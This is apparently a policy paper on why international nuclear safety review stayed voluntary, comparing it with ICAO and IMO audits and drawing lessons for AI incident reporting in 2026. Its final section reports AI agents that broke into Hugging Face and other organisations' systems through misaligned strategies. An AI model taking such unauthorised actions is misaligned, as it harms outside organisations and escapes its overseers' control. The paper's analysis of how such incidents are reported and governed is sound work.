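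By 2010 WANO had reviewed every commercial nuclear power plant in the world. The IAEA had reviewed only 61 of 412 reactors by 1991. WANO could review every plant partly because it did not need governments to agree. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it reviewed Iran's Bushehr plant before start-up in 2011, although Iran has never joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

WANO had reviewed every plant by 2010, including Fukushima Daiichi, but this did not prevent the accident there a year later. Its reviewers concentrated on how operators ran their plants. They had not looked closely at whether a plant's design could survive the natural hazards at its site, which was the main problem at Fukushima.

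WANO responded by shortening the interval between reviews from six years to four, with a follow-up visit halfway. It also began reviewing company headquarters and considering how to assess some aspects of design. Régaldo (2013), in *WANO actions to reinforce the Operators Safety Culture worldwide*, told an IAEA audience that membership was voluntary but that members had to host reviews and correct problems promptly. If a chief executive fails to do so, WANO's board or a team of other chief executives talks to that executive directly.

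This sanction is weaker than INPO's because it does not threaten a company's insurance. WANO's then chief executive nonetheless told Nuclear Engineering International that every member plant had had at least one review within the required time. Companies may comply because the public will judge them all by the worst operator. A review also does a company little harm, because nobody outside learns what the reviewers found. In 2012, WANO's president suggested publishing the reviews, but Régaldo, its chairman, refused because he thought people would speak less openly.

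### Civil aviation

Civil aviation's audits of governments closely resemble Ireland's 1986 idea of inspecting nuclear regulators. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards for crews, aircraft and airlines, and each government has to make sure its own airlines meet them. At ICAO's 1992 assembly, governments raised concerns that some countries seemed unable to do this, according to *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*.

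In 1992, before ICAO acted, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assessing whether the regulators of countries with airlines flying to the United States met ICAO's standards. If a regulator fell short, its country's airlines could not start new services to the United States. From 1994 the FAA also published its findings. Aviation law made this possible because an airline needs a country's permission to fly there, and under the Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty, governments need not recognise each other's licences and certificates unless these meet ICAO's minimum standards.

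A government that expected to fail the American assessment had little to lose from an ICAO audit. It might even prefer one, because ICAO used the same criteria for every country, including the United States. Pressure from the FAA's assessments was probably important in getting governments to accept compulsory audits, although ICAO does not mention the FAA in its own account of them.

ICAO wrote *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* for the IAEA's 2011 conference, so the governments then discussing Amano's proposals had the aviation example available. The paper explains that some countries complained in 1995 that ICAO had no way to check whether governments met their obligations. ICAO set up voluntary, donation-funded assessments. It carried out 67 within two years, and these confirmed that safety oversight was a problem worldwide. In 1997 a conference of national aviation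 chiefs recommended a compulsory programme.

ICAO's assembly endorsed compulsory audits for all 185 members in the autumn of 1998, and they began on 1 January 1999. Warwick, who covered the assembly for the trade press, wrote that the programme gave ICAO its first "enforcement" powers. Open resistance seems to have been slight by then. The voluntary assessments had already produced evidence of a problem, and ICAO funded the new audits from its regular budget, so poorer countries did not have to pay for their own.

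ICAO made its safety audits compulsory without amending the Chicago Convention. Its assembly passed a resolution, and every government then had to sign the same agreement, without changes, on how the audits would work. IAEA members could have adopted a similar agreement in 2011, but they let each country decide whether to invite a review.

The first ICAO audits covered the rules on personnel licences, aircraft operations and airworthiness. From 2005 they covered all of ICAO's safety-related standards. ICAO says its auditors made about 40 visits a year between then and 2010. Every country had to host at least one visit in that period. The auditors check whether a government has the laws, inspectors and procedures to supervise aviation. They do not approve individual aircraft, so ICAO does not need experts in every design.

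ICAO also published more of its findings. In the voluntary programme, only the country concerned saw the results. From 1999 all members received a summary. After 2004 they received the full report, and the public could read a summary. In 2010 the assembly asked for a way to make the most serious unresolved concerns public. ICAO found that countries fixed problems faster when others could see them, whereas WANO's chairman expected openness to make people less frank. Both may be right, because WANO's reviewers rely on what plant staff tell them, while ICAO can learn much of what it needs from a country's laws and records.

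ICAO cannot ground an airline or fine a government that turns its auditors away. But other governments could treat the refusal as a reason to ban that country's airlines. For a country that depends on tourism or trade, a ban could cost more than any penalty an international agency is likely to impose.

### Shipping

Shipping took much longer to reach the same point. A shipowner can register a vessel in almost any country willing to accept it, and that country, the flag state, must ensure the ship meets international rules. Some flag states supervised their ships badly. *Historic background*, by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, traces the audits of flag states to a UN commission on sustainable development, which asked the IMO for binding measures to make all flag states apply the rules.

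Several countries proposed an IMO audit scheme in April 2002. Others objected that it singled out flag states, so the IMO extended it to cover what governments do in their ports and coastal waters. In November 2003 the IMO's assembly chose to make the scheme voluntary. Audits began in September 2006 and had covered 67 member states by the end of 2015, a number ICAO had reached in two years.

The IMO's assembly decided in November 2009 to phase in compulsory audits. Lloyd's List's *IMO to make controversial audit scheme mandatory* shows that the decision still had critics. The new rules were originally due to apply from January 2015, according to the International Hydrographic Organization's *IMO Audit Scheme*. They took effect a year late, on 1 January 2016, almost 14 years after the first proposal. ICAO had taken less than four years after the complaints of 1995 to make its audits compulsory.

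Unlike ICAO, the IMO amended its treaties, including the main conventions on safety at sea and pollution from ships. A rule called tacit acceptance made this fairly easy. Technical amendments to the safety convention take effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A government that does nothing is therefore treated as agreeing, whereas under the Convention on Nuclear Safety it is treated as refusing.

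The audits became "a treaty obligation", in the words of IMO's *Member State Audit Scheme*, but the IMO cannot detain a ship or fine a government that refuses an audit. The pressure to accept one comes from port inspections, since any country can inspect a foreign ship in its ports and hold it there if it is unsafe. Since 2011, European and Canadian inspectors, who share a common system, have classed a ship as low-risk only if, among other conditions, the IMO has audited its flag state, the country where it is registered. Low-risk ships face fewer inspections, which saves their owners time and money, so a flag state that avoided an audit would be less attractive to good shipowners.

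This pressure is weaker than in aviation, because a ship from an unaudited country can still trade. The audits were also slow. MarineLink (2018) reported 56 compulsory audits by early November 2018, or about 20 a year. At that rate, the IMO would need almost nine years to audit each of its roughly 170 members once.

### What the global nuclear treaties lacked

The table compares these schemes with the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The middle column shows how each rule becomes binding on a member that would rather avoid it.

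| Scheme | How a reluctant member becomes bound | Who can make refusal costly |
|---|---|---|
| EU nuclear safety directive | A majority vote in the Council | The Court of Justice |
| INPO | Condition of membership | Insurers and other power companies |
| WANO | Condition of membership | Other power companies |
| ICAO audits | An assembly resolution and a standard agreement | Countries where its airlines want to fly |
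| IMO audits | Amendments that take effect unless enough governments object | Port inspectors |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Only by its own ratification | Nobody |

Control of market access explains compulsory review best in aviation and fairly well in shipping. Aircraft and ships have to enter other countries to earn money, and those countries can turn them away or delay them. A reactor stays where it is and sells most of its electricity at home, so when the Soviet Union declined to have its reactors inspected, Austria had no access to withhold.

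The nearest nuclear equivalent would have been a rule that supplier countries could sell reactors only to customers that accepted outside reviews, a stricter version of the export ban that Senator Graham proposed in 1994. This would have put pressure on countries that buy their reactors and fuel abroad, but it would have had little effect on the United States, Russia, France or China, which build their own reactors.

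The voluntary stage mattered less than the aviation case suggests. ICAO's voluntary assessments helped by showing governments that the problem was real. But the IAEA has been sending voluntary missions to plants since 1982, longer than ICAO, the IMO or WANO ran voluntary programmes before making theirs compulsory. By 1991 governments had enough evidence of unsafe reactors to justify compulsory reviews, but no country could shut another's power plants out of its market for refusing a review.

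## Why the accidents did not produce compulsory review

Between 1986 and 2015, governments made five attempts to tighten international rules after reactor accidents. The table scores each attempt by the five obligations a safety treaty can impose: reporting accidents (1), reporting on one's own safety system (2), admitting outside reviewers (3), meeting technical standards (4) and obeying an international regulator (5).

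| Attempt | Trigger | Highest step proposed | Step made binding | Main supporters of the highest step | Main opponents | Time from accident to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention | Chernobyl | 1 | 1 | Almost all IAEA members | None opposed the duty itself | 6 months |
| Mandatory standards with inspections | Chernobyl | 4 | None | Austria, Finland, West Germany | United States, France, Canada | About 2 years |
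| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Chernobyl, and worry about other Soviet-designed reactors | 5 | 2 | Three governments without reactors | 21 of the 24 governments GAO interviewed | 8 years to adoption, 10½ to entry into force |
| IAEA action plan | Fukushima | 4 | None | Russia, Switzerland | United States, China, India, Pakistan | 6 months |
| Swiss amendment | Fukushima | 4 | None | Switzerland, most EU countries | United States, Russia, Canada | 3 years 11 months |

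Every attempt to make outside reviews or technical standards binding worldwide failed, and Fukushima led to no new legal duties. At least seven explanations are possible, and several could be true at once. A good explanation should also fit the cases where outside review did become compulsory, such as civil aviation and the European Union.

### Sovereignty

Opponents of compulsory review usually said that reactor safety was a national responsibility. In GAO's 1993 interviews, 21 governments rejected an international regulator, mainly because they thought it would infringe their sovereignty.

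A principled objection to foreign inspectors does not explain why governments resisted compulsory review. Most countries let the IAEA check their nuclear material, and every member of ICAO, the UN aviation agency, accepted safety audits. France and Canada opposed international control in 1986 but wanted stricter international action in 2011, although their sovereignty had not changed. The United States also campaigned against the Swiss amendment, which would not have sent foreign inspectors into any plant.

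The IAEA once had more power over safety than it used. According to Washington, its 1960 rules let it make agreements with countries it assisted that allowed it to send safety inspectors to their nuclear facilities. It made a few such agreements but never sent an inspector uninvited. In 1976 it replaced the rules on "inspections" with references to "safety missions".

Part of the reason was that the IAEA's board came to trust governments to keep reactors safe out of self-interest, at least the small reactors in the agency's projects. That self-interest is probably also the best explanation of why weapons inspections became compulsory and safety inspections did not. Other countries have an obvious reason to check whether a government is secretly diverting plutonium, because it would hope to gain from doing so. But an accident at a dangerous reactor is likely to harm the country that runs it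 first, so its neighbours can tell themselves that its government will be careful. Chernobyl showed how unreliable that assumption was, since the Soviet Union had run the reactor and then suffered far more from the accident than any other country.

Governments therefore gave up some sovereignty when they got something valuable in return or would have lost something by refusing.

### The cost of old reactors

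If governments mainly wanted to avoid paying for refits, those with many old reactors would have objected most, especially to rules that covered existing plants. The dispute over the Swiss amendment fits this well, as does the softer wording on closing old plants in the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

France supported the amendment despite having 58 reactors. French plants were already undergoing an expensive refit, so the amendment would have cost them little extra and might have pushed foreign competitors to spend more. Not all European companies shared their governments' enthusiasm. Hibbs reports that nuclear firms in Europe feared their governments would overlook the differences between operating old and new designs. A government's position therefore depended on more than what its industry wanted.

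Some governments also had urgent reasons to accept more risk. Washington argues that the Soviet Union cared far more about its energy problems than about the possibility of an accident, and that some of its successor states made the same choice. Armenia, which was short of energy, reopened a nuclear plant it had shut.

Cost is a weaker explanation for the resistance to outside reviews, because a review team cannot order a refit. China had less to fear from modern standards than the United States because it was building new reactors, yet it was among the countries that stressed national authority in 2011. Governments may have worried that foreign criticism would create pressure to spend money. If so, they could have let the IAEA choose the plants and asked it to keep the reports confidential.

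### Who bears the risk and who must consent

Neighbouring countries share the danger from a reactor, but only the country that runs it can agree to an inspection. If this mismatch helped keep review voluntary, we would expect countries without reactors to have pushed for strict rules and usually lost.

GAO's 1993 interviews closely fit this, as three of the four governments without an active nuclear power programme wanted strict rules and none of the other 20 did. Even in a small sample, that difference is unlikely to be a coincidence.

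Treaty theory helps explain why the neighbours lost. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, distinguishes between benefits that treaty members can withhold from outsiders and benefits they cannot. A country can charge lower tariffs on goods from members than on goods from outsiders. But when it cuts its emissions of gases that damage the ozone layer, outsiders benefit as much as members do. Gilligan considers cooperation harder in the second case, partly because members cannot direct punishment at a single cheating member.

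Reactor safety is like the ozone layer in that a country benefits whether or not it joins a treaty. A safer Soviet reactor would have protected Austria either way, and Austria had no reactors of its own to make less safe in retaliation. Aviation is more like trade, because a country can refuse entry to one foreign airline and admit the rest. The European Union had similar power over countries that wanted to join it.

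The mismatch explains who lost better than it explains who asked for strict rules. In 1986, Finland and West Germany proposed rules that would have bound their own 25 reactors. Fukushima did very little harm outside Japan, but the governments that asked for stricter rules afterward included France, Russia and Canada, all of which ran reactors.

### Strict treaties and the number of members

Opponents of binding standards often argued that a strict treaty would drive away the countries with the worst reactors. Political scientists call this a trade-off between depth and participation.

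Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Other scholars had noticed that states usually comply with treaties even when nobody enforces them, and had concluded that enforcement mattered little. Downs and his co-authors reply that governments can keep a good record by choosing treaties that require little of them, just as a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals can still play almost perfectly if it switches from Mahler to Haydn.

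In the paper's example, two countries each start with a tariff of 100 percent. Both would gain from mutual cuts, but each would gain more in the short run by cheating, and the temptation grows faster than the benefit as the cuts get deeper. The threat of two periods of retaliation can hold both countries to a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The figures depend on the assumptions, but the general result is that deeper agreements need stronger punishments.

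The nuclear record is consistent with the idea that demanding rules need strong penalties. The Convention on Nuclear Safety has no penalties, and in 2017 most parties with nuclear power said they expected no difficulty in applying the principles of the Vienna Declaration. Rules were more demanding where a court could impose fines, an insurer could refuse cover or a government could keep out an airline. The World Association of Nuclear Operators fits less well, because it requires companies to admit reviewers even though its sanctions are mild.

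Burns gives another example from nuclear law. Nearly every country with an operating nuclear plant has joined the safety conventions, which describe the duties of operators and regulators only in general terms. The liability conventions, which cover compensation for accident damage, are much more specific and have had more trouble attracting members.

Statistical research suggests that the effect of strict terms on whether countries join a treaty depends on the kind of term. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) analysed more than 200 global environmental treaties in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* Fewer countries ratified treaties with specific obligations, but provisions for monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference. More countries joined treaties that offered financial or technical assistance, or that had a procedure for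 settling disputes.

If the same is true of nuclear safety, the negotiators of 1994 could have kept their general principles and added compulsory visits without losing many members. They could also have attracted members by offering the help that Pakistan and others wanted. But the study covers only treaties that governments managed to conclude, and it acknowledges that the hardest problems may never produce one. For example, governments removed random selection from the 2011 plan for IAEA reviews before there was anything to ratify.

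Two of the same researchers, Spilker and Koubi, also reached a less encouraging result. They studied 162 countries and 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000, and found that countries were less likely to ratify "hard" treaties. Hard law generally means precise, binding obligations that a third party such as a court can interpret, while soft law is looser in at least one of these respects. Countries were also less likely to ratify if their constitution required a legislative supermajority. This fits the United States, where treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

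Governments can agree on soft law faster than on binding law, and they can revise it if technology changes, as the United States pointed out in 2015. But the EU's directive shows that a binding law can be flexible too, so the wish for flexibility is a better reason to write a legal duty in general terms than to avoid one.

Gilligan also disputes the trade-off itself, arguing that it arises when every member has to adopt the same policy. Suppose eleven countries, ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution, vote on a common limit. The sixth country's preference wins. If only the five most willing countries take part, the third country's preference wins, and the limit is stricter. But if each country can accept a different limit, the reluctant ones can join without weakening what the others do.

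A reactor treaty could set strict duties for new plants and looser ones for old plants. The Swiss amendment came close to this, requiring only "appropriate" improvements to existing reactors. Its opponents still refused to make it law, so a uniform standard was not their only objection.

Governments were still divided over binding technical duties when Switzerland proposed its amendment, 19 years after the original convention. They had reviewed one another's reports for about 15 years without coming to want the same things. Research on trade agreements would have suggested better prospects for the amendment. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that large groups of states have trouble agreeing on deep commitments at first because they want different things, but they expect this problem to be absent in follow-up agreements.

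### Consensus and the power to refuse

Under a consensus rule, one large operator can hold up a text. This helps explain why the action plan became weaker between drafts in August 2011, and why the 2015 conference produced only a declaration. But consensus does not seem to have been the main obstacle, because governments did not get much further when they could vote.

The Swiss amendment could have been put to a vote, but Switzerland didn't force one because the countries that lost would have remained free to ignore the result. Under the nuclear treaties, an amendment bound only the countries that ratified it, and this mattered more than the voting rules. EU governments and ICAO's members had procedures that bound reluctant governments too.

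The need for consensus also did not stop governments from agreeing on an accident-reporting treaty in 1986, though it allowed a few of them to keep nuclear weapons out of the duty to report.

### Fading attention

Public policy researchers call a sudden, rare and harmful event, such as a reactor accident, a focusing event. According to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, such an event can expose policy failures, mobilise people who want change and open a "window of opportunity". The idea comes partly from the political scientist John Kingdon, who argued that reform becomes likely when a recognised problem, a workable solution and political willingness come together. Reform does not always follow. *Policy Shock*, a book about how industrialised democracies respond to crises, describes responses ranging from cosmetic measures that hide inaction to tighter standards.

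Kingdon's idea fits the events of 1986 well. Soviet silence was the problem, and the IAEA's 1985 guidelines gave negotiators a text to start from. Supporters of compulsory inspections had no comparable draft, and nobody had made a specific proposal by 1988. But a lack of preparation does not explain the outcome in 2011, because by then the IAEA had been running review missions for almost 30 years and its head had a plan that did not need a treaty.

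Fading attention was probably not the main reason review stayed voluntary. Governments did weaken the 2011 action plan as memories of Fukushima faded. But they rejected compulsory standards in 1986, when attention to Chernobyl was at its height, and accepted the broader duties of the Convention on Nuclear Safety eight years later. Washington links the growing acceptance of safety as an international concern partly to the end of the Cold War and to greater contact between Western and Eastern Europe. The EU made reviews of national regulators compulsory in 2009, when there had been no recent reactor disaster.

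The IAEA carried out more voluntary reviews after Chernobyl, sending 10 missions to plants in 1987 alone, compared with 13 from 1983 to 1986, according to figures Washington cites. After Fukushima, requests for missions to plants did not appear to have risen by May 2013. The review programme was still new in 1986, which may explain some of the difference.

### Blaming another country

In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”*, Blandford and May write that people often respond to an accident abroad by saying that their own country does not build its reactors that way. After Chernobyl, the claim was true in the West. Washington notes that Western regulators would never have licensed that type of reactor. A government that believed the fault lay in Soviet engineering had less reason to accept inspectors at home.

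After Fukushima the United States could not blame a foreign design. Burns points out that the plant's reactors came from General Electric and were similar to some in the United States. Yet the American government was no more open to international rules in 2011 than in 1986, which suggests that blaming a foreign design had not been decisive after Chernobyl.

Governments could still blame Japan's regulator. Hibbs concluded that Japan had apparently failed to meet its existing treaty duties to keep its regulator independent and choose safe sites. But many governments, including the US government, also looked for weaknesses at home. Blame may have influenced the remedy they chose, because a country that has broken existing rules seems to need better compliance more than new rules.

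### Whether compulsory review would have made reactors safer

Perhaps governments rejected compulsory review because it would not have worked. There is a serious case for this view:

- Reviewers had been to Japan before 2011, and Fukushima Daiichi still wasn't ready for the tsunami.
- At many of the worst reactors, everyone already knew what was wrong. The owners of old Soviet-designed plants needed money and alternative sources of electricity, which an inspector could not supply.
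- Experienced reviewers are scarce, and a compulsory programme might have sent them to places that had no intention of listening.
- A host that has asked for advice may speak more openly than one that has to let the team in.
- It is hard to show that one way of regulating reactors is safer than another. As Washington notes, an operator can often compensate for a fault in an old design by changing how it runs the plant.

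The industry had also become used to learning from accidents without being compelled to. I'MTech's *Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima* traces this attitude to 1979, when experts stopped treating serious accidents as inconceivable and began treating them as opportunities to improve.

The European stress tests after Fukushima provide some evidence for both sides. Burns reports that they covered 152 reactors, including 15 in Ukraine and 5 in Switzerland. Regulators concluded that plants needed safety improvements, but not that any plant had to stop operating, so the tests uncovered no emergency that regulators had missed. The tests were nominally voluntary, and national regulators would have found some of the same problems on their own, so the tests cannot show how much compulsory foreign review would add.

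The failure in Japan is also weaker evidence against compulsory review than it seems, because the plant's reviewers had paid little attention to natural hazards and nobody could require the regulator to accept a follow-up visit. A compulsory system could have had the same faults, but it could also have required visits to check whether Japan had acted on the advice.

Accident rates cannot show whether international review prevents disasters, because disasters are too rare. About 400 to 440 reactors were operating between Chernobyl and Fukushima, which comes to roughly 10,000 reactor-years, or one disaster per 5,000 reactor-years. If the IAEA had picked a tenth of the world's reactors at random for review in 2011, it would have reviewed about 44. Only about 0.03 such disasters would be expected among them over three years, so even a review that prevented every accident would have shown no measurable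 effect.

Researchers would have to measure things that happen more often, such as unplanned shutdowns, equipment failures and the time plants take to fix known faults. Several comparisons would be useful:

1. The operators' association made reviews an obligation of membership in the mid-2000s. If plants that had avoided reviews until then improved faster afterwards than plants that had always invited them, compulsion probably helped.
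2. The EU has required reviews of regulators since 2009. Researchers could compare how quickly EU countries and similar countries outside the EU act on reviewers' findings.
3. ICAO could not audit every country at once. Safety records in countries it audited early and late might show whether the audits made a difference, provided that it did not choose the most dangerous countries first.
4. A random draw like the one proposed in 2011 would be the best test, because the reactors chosen would differ from the others only by chance.

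Hibbs thinks that the Convention on Nuclear Safety may have raised standards but that nobody can really quantify its success. Much of the data needed to do so is confidential.

Whether reviews would have worked is also a separate question from why governments rejected them. In February 1993, the American representative at an IAEA meeting said the new convention should create a compulsory process for putting peer pressure on countries with weak safety programmes. The United States evidently believed that outside pressure could improve safety in other countries. Yet the following year its officials objected to letting the IAEA check national reports for completeness and consistency, which was very unlikely to make any reactor less safe. Opponents may have sincerely doubted that reviews would work, but that was probably not their only reason for rejecting them. Their internal papers from 1986,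 2011 and 2014 would be better evidence of their motives than their public statements.

### What two accidents can show

The table's five rows cover only two accidents, and the outcomes were not independent. Both accidents involved the same agency and many of the same governments. The treaty that followed Chernobyl also affected the debate after Fukushima, because opponents of new rules could argue that countries should make better use of that treaty instead. A government that had spent years defending voluntary review in the 1980s had reason to defend it again after Fukushima.

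It is also hard to tell which explanation is right, because there are more explanations than accidents. The United States had the most reactors, many of them old, a strong national regulator, and a Senate that can block treaties. It opposed compulsory international review after both accidents. Its opposition therefore fits the explanations based on sovereignty, cost and ratification equally well, and there is no case in which it supported a binding worldwide inspection system and the system still failed.

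Chernobyl did great damage abroad and Fukushima did very little, yet neither accident made international review compulsory. This suggests that harm to neighbouring countries is not enough to bring it about, though by the time of Fukushima the Cold War had also ended and a treaty was in place.

Comparisons with other fields are more informative because the outcomes differ. They suggest that governments and companies accept reviewers when refusing would mean losing something they need, such as airline routes, insurance or EU membership. But these fields were chosen because outside review became compulsory in them. A fairer test would include industries in which governments had similar leverage but never used it.

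## What the nuclear record predicts for AI after a serious incident

No worldwide treaty requires governments to tell each other about AI accidents. The binding rules on AI incidents come mainly from the European Union and a few American states, and they apply to companies. These rules had an early test in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) broke into other organisations' systems.

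### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act for such models. They must report "without undue delay" and explain what they are doing about them. The Act's definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is still not entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be.

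A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds reporting deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Signatories also agree to have outside experts test their most capable models, with exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified tester.

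The AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, fine the developer and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. No international body has comparable authority over a power reactor.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety procedures. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. Neither law requires developers to admit outside auditors.

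American companies have promised audits voluntarily. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, says the White House announced deadlines in December. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027.

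Under the accord, companies hire their own auditors. A country that invites an IAEA review mission decides much about the visit, but the IAEA sends the experts, so in this respect a company has more control over its reviewers than a government does. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the accord may become binding, because the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

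The table places these rules on the scale of five obligations that a reactor safety treaty can impose.

| Obligation | European Union | United States | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an accident | Compulsory for companies | Compulsory in California, and in New York from 2027 | None |
| Reporting on one's own safety system | Compulsory for companies | Compulsory in California for large developers | None |
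| Admitting outside reviewers | The AI Office can evaluate a model | Voluntary, under the accord | None |
| Meeting technical standards | A general duty to assess and reduce serious risks | None in these laws | None |
| Obeying an international regulator | The AI Office can restrict a model | None | None |

Governments have taken some joint action on AI, even though the last column is empty. In 2024 the Council of Europe completed a convention on AI that countries outside Europe can also join. Its parties accept general principles and report on how they apply them. That November the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, a political commitment that involves no reporting. The UN General Assembly has set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, but the panel's reports are "non-prescriptive" and cover only non-military AI.

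### After the Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls it the most severe activity of this kind that the company has found from its models. A model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible. OpenAI first treated the break-in as a security problem, and later concluded that, to solve hard tasks, its models had turned to misaligned strategies, which their developers did not intend.

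The reporting duty worked unevenly. According to Hennis (*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, 2026), OpenAI filed a serious-incident report that the AI Act may not have required. Herbosch (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv. Collins (*OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, 2026) describes a cross-border case that OpenAI did not disclose promptly.

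These cases raise the same problem as the phrase "radiological safety significance" in the 1986 treaty on reporting nuclear accidents. A company, like a government with a damaged reactor, has to judge for itself whether an event is serious enough to report.

The EU AI Office had a power to demand information that the IAEA lacked when it asked governments about the ruthenium cloud of 2017. In October 2026 the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the Hugging Face break-in and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the requests as the first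 test of enforcement. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the EU AI Act covers the incidents. One likely reason is that the Act mainly regulates models that companies have put on the market.

In the United States, the incidents led to a brief push for legislation. Congress could already work from a House draft, reported in June, that would override state AI laws for three years and that a safety group considered too weak (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 10 September, senators from both parties seemed ready to introduce a safety bill as early as the following week (Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). A day later, they disagreed about how far it should go (Gold, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026).

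*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft under negotiation that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government stop unsafe models, and override state laws. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of campaign groups asked for binding standards set by the government and compulsory, independent audits. They also wanted states to remain free to go further than Congress.

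The talks had stalled by 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. That day the president and the six companies signed their voluntary accord. Soon afterwards a Republican objection blocked a separate safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*. The bipartisan effort had gone from momentum to stalemate in 19 days, about as long as governments took in August 2011 to make the IAEA's draft action plan voluntary.

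The events of 2026 fit the nuclear pattern closely, but they are a weak test of it because the break-in did far less damage than either reactor accident and Congress may still return to the subject. A worse incident could produce a different result.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had independently found flaws in encryption methods now used online while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they matter to every country that relies on those methods. The companies had told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the methods or say exactly when they had found the flaws.

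Nobody had yet been harmed, so the laws on incident reporting probably did not apply. The companies chose to report the weaknesses to Washington, so what other governments learned before the public announcements depended largely on what American officials told them.

The official descriptions were also hard to reconcile. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, in a notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a joint statement the same day, the agency and two other federal bodies reported no immediate and widespread threat. A foreign government with only these texts would have known to move to newer encryption, but not which of its systems to replace first.

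The companies had a good reason for secrecy. A precise warning about broken encryption could help an attacker, whereas a warning about radioactive iodine does not make the iodine more dangerous. The 1986 treaty lets a government mark information as confidential, but that would not be enough if some governments receiving the warning might exploit the weakness themselves. An AI reporting treaty would therefore need a separate rule for dangers that disclosure could worsen, though negotiators might well leave such dangers out.

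### Proposals for a treaty or an IAEA for AI

Many researchers want much more than reporting. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In a prominent 2023 proposal, OpenAI's Sam Altman and two colleagues suggested an international agency like the IAEA that could inspect the most capable systems and require audits.

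The IAEA can insist on its safeguards inspections but not on safety reviews, so an "IAEA for AI" could mean an agency with compulsory inspections or one with voluntary reviews. People who want an AI agency to have the power to inspect for safety are asking for something governments have refused the IAEA since 1986.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares treaty proposals made since 2023. Most would regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The suggested limits range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. Some proposals would also reserve the most powerful systems for a single international laboratory or ban them until developers could make them safe.

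These limits on computation would go out of date quickly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less of it. One proposal would have governments review its limit at least once a year, and two other researchers suggest a review every couple of months. Governments could not do this through a treaty like the Convention on Nuclear Safety, where three-quarters of the parties must ratify any amendment. They would have to put the limit in an annex that officials could change without ratification.

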